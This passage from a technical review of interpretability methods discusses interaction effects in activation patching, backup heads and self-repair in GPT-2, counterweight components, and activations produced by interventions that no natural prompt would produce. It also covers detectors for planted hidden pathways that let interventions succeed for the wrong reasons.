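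For an edge with several hops, a PIE near zero is therefore weak evidence that a hop is unimportant. The hop may affect routing while the content is missing from the counterfactual prompt. The TIE finds such hops but doesn't show how they connect. For that, Vaidyanathan and colleagues remove heads in pairs and measure how much one head's TIE changes once the other is gone. The change was negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with one of the nine earlier heads, so each head mattered less without the other. The largest change was −0.503, for S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5. Removing the S-inhibition head cuts the induction head's effect from 1.08 to about 0.58, as expected if much of the induction head's signal passes through it, though path patching would have to confirm that route.

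### The choice of counterfactual

Using more similar prompts makes the two rankings agree, but it can do so by hiding part of the mechanism. When the counterfactual swaps the two names, even the TIE leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with unrelated names. Heimersheim and Nanda list what different name changes can reveal. Adapted to the clean prompt "Mary and John … John", their list includes:

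| Counterfactual names | What patching can reveal |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | which name is the answer, and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | which name is the answer, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | whether a name repeats at all |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all the relevant components |

In the second row, the repeated name is in the same position as in the clean prompt. Patching the heads that encode its position therefore changes little, because that information is the same in both prompts.

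Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes when exploring a circuit and broad ones when confirming it. Narrow changes help show what each component tracks, and they make denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive. A researcher who reports only the results of narrow changes could conclude that induction heads play no part in the task. With broad changes, the ranking depends heavily on whether the experiment uses noising or denoising.

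### Removing groups of heads

Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with their counterfactual outputs lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing only the circuit's heads caused the larger drop in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

The larger intervention gives every head at every position its counterfactual output, and the last token is the same in both prompts, so no information from the clean names can reach the end of the sentence. The model therefore produces its counterfactual answer, and 3.68 is the total effect of changing the prompt. The circuit's TIE is 129% of that total.

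The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the preference for "Mary" by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08 once the circuit is gone. The joint effect is therefore about 2.5 less than the sum of the separate effects, 4.75 + 1.44. No single number describes how much these heads contribute, and no score for an individual head would have predicted the reversal.

For n components, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect equals the sum of the separate TIEs plus a term for every subset of two or more components. These terms can be positive or negative. On the later-year task, ablating MLP 1 of GPT-2 small lowered performance by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891, because each MLP partly compensates for the other.

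The sign of a pair's term thus helps distinguish a chain from a backup. Removing both parts has a smaller effect than the sum of the separate effects if they form a chain, and a larger effect if one backs up the other. When Kendiukhov ablated three features at a time in Geneformer, 94.1% of 5,000 measured effects were consistent with a chain and 0.14% with a backup, though an effect that has levelled off would also look like a chain.

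### Backup heads and self-repair

Four of the eight backup heads in the Mary-and-John circuit behave like name movers, and all four have a negative INT. Three of the four have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are removed, with the TIE changing by at most 0.02, so their negative INT does not mean that they step in when the name movers fail.

Other heads do respond when the name movers are removed. Head 10.2 has an INT of only −0.07, but its TIE rises from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 switches from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). A head's interaction with the rest of the model doesn't show which other heads it can replace, so finding backups still requires removing the heads they back up.

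The effect also occurs outside this circuit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's direct effect on the top token's logit, then measured its total effect by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts and letting the rest of the model respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also break later layers.

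In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest when middle layers were ablated, restoring about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without it.

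Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single heads on ordinary text, across several model families. They define self-repair as the part of the lost direct effect that doesn't show up in the output. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

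Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalization, without any head or MLP responding. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so normalization divides by a smaller number and enlarges the remaining contributions. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and removing the head lowers the divisor by about 2%. The remaining 14.5 then grows to about 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21, less than half of what the head contributed.

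### A response or a standing opposition

The word "repair" suggests that something notices the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components were opposing the ablated one all along, and that an ablation only releases this opposition. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these core neurons in steps between their values for a true and a false statement, and measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict at each step. Their proposed law is

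contribution = own + γλ

where λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it has the opposite value. The slope γ is negative for a "counterweight". With own = 1 and γ = −2, a counterweight contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 when the signal is gone. A researcher who ran only the ablation would think that a component had come to the rescue, although it had followed the same straight line throughout.

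Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three settings predicted two others fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. The slope is closely related to an interaction because it measures how one component's effect changes with another's state. In the Mary-and-John circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

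The evidence here favours a gradual response over a switch. But Ahmad and colleagues chose the components for their connection to words such as "true" and "false", and most of the results come from one task with one answer token. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda found, but the two studies used different interventions. Giving a neuron its value from the opposite statement doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, whereas removing a head often does.

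### What freezing attention changes

An experimenter can prevent later heads from compensating by freezing them, but the experiment then answers a different question:

| Held at clean values after the ablation | What the change in the output measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | the loss after every later part has responded |
| Later attention patterns | the loss when later heads can copy new content but not attend elsewhere |
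| Later attention outputs | the loss when only MLPs and normalization can respond |
| Attention outputs, MLPs and normalization | the head's direct effect on the output |

Freezing later attention outputs stops later heads from compensating for changes to an earlier head, and also from passing on that head's effect. For a name mover, this reveals a contribution that other heads would have masked. For an induction head in the same circuit, it removes nearly all of the measured effect, because the head works through later heads. The third row still includes some self-repair, and Rushing and Nanda found a significant difference between freezing everything downstream and freezing everything except the normalization factor.

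For an edge between two features at one position, freezing attention can likewise reveal a strong direct effect that later heads had mostly cancelled.

### States that no prompt produces

Two of the four runs used to compute each INT are hybrids that combine activations from two prompts. Even if the head's output is ordinary, its sum with the other prompt's residual stream may not be. The Hessian is also averaged over the region between the natural and hybrid states, so a large interaction could reflect how the model behaves on activations that never occur in normal runs.

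Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can produce activations unlike natural ones. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside. They tested adding the mean difference between two classes, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and patching learned directions. All three produced activations further from the natural ones than natural samples are from each other. They did not test patching whole heads.

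A departure is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, but harmful if it activates a "hidden pathway". In a small constructed network, Grant and colleagues shift an example of class B towards class A, and the network classifies it as A. But this output comes entirely from a unit that no natural example of either class activates, so the intervention seems to confirm the hypothesis while revealing nothing about how the network normally recognizes class A.

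To address this, Grant and colleagues add a training term that keeps patched activations near natural ones with the intended properties. On an artificial task, the term reduced the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. It applies to methods that learn which direction to patch, so it has no obvious use when the experimenter patches a fixed head. Grant and colleagues also stress that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

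A simpler remedy is to flag unusual activations. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, computes each patched activation's Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far it is from the average relative to the usual spread. The library flags distances above 2 and counts a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference. Taken literally, a threshold of 2 is far too low, because a typical sample from a normal distribution in 768 dimensions has a distance of about 28. The second rule would also count any flagged patch that worked as harmful.

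Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance can identify the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions had relied on them. They scored each detector on how well it picked out the right answers that came from a planted pathway, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a pronoun task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing, because successes through a planted pathway tended to look more natural than genuine ones. Mahalanobis distance gave inconsistent results across models and tasks.

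Liu and Chen got better results by looking downstream. They forced each later neuron back into the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A refined version helped in only some cases.

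In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on subject-verb agreement, but only for a search barred from using the genuine direction. So the objection seems most serious for interventions that an optimizer has tuned to succeed. Liu and Chen patched the residual stream rather than single heads, and their check can't detect unusual combinations, so the low figures don't rule out the problem in the hybrid runs of a mediation analysis.

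### Removing the interaction or reporting it

A measure of what one head does regardless of the others should not change with them, which is a good argument for removing the interaction. The PIE is the obvious candidate, but it still depends on the others because it holds the bypass at baseline, a particular state of the rest of the model in which the routing heads look useless. Using more similar prompts shrinks the interaction but may hide the same heads. Treating a group of heads as one component moves the problem to the interaction between groups.

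Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full search over combinations is guaranteed to control for interactions. The 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit alone have about 67 million subsets. They therefore recommend reporting the interaction (INT) as a finding, as some epidemiologists do. In this circuit, the interaction's sign and size largely match the heads' known roles. All three name movers have a negative INT, and the heads that detect repetition have a positive INT with a pure indirect effect (PIE) near zero. The negative name movers have a positive INT and a negative PIE.

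The match is less impressive as evidence that the method can discover roles, because years of work on an unusually modular circuit had already established them. The same sign can also correspond to different relationships. Induction heads and negative name movers both have a positive INT, but removing an S-inhibition head makes induction heads less useful and negative name movers less harmful. A hybrid state that no prompt produces could also give either sign.

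Reporting the interaction takes little extra compute, however. A study that already runs the noising experiment needs only one more patched run per head and prompt pair to get the PIE and INT. Testing all pairs of GPT-2 small's heads would take 10,296 joint ablations per prompt pair, which is feasible for a model of this size but not for a large one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest using the single-head values to choose which combinations to test.
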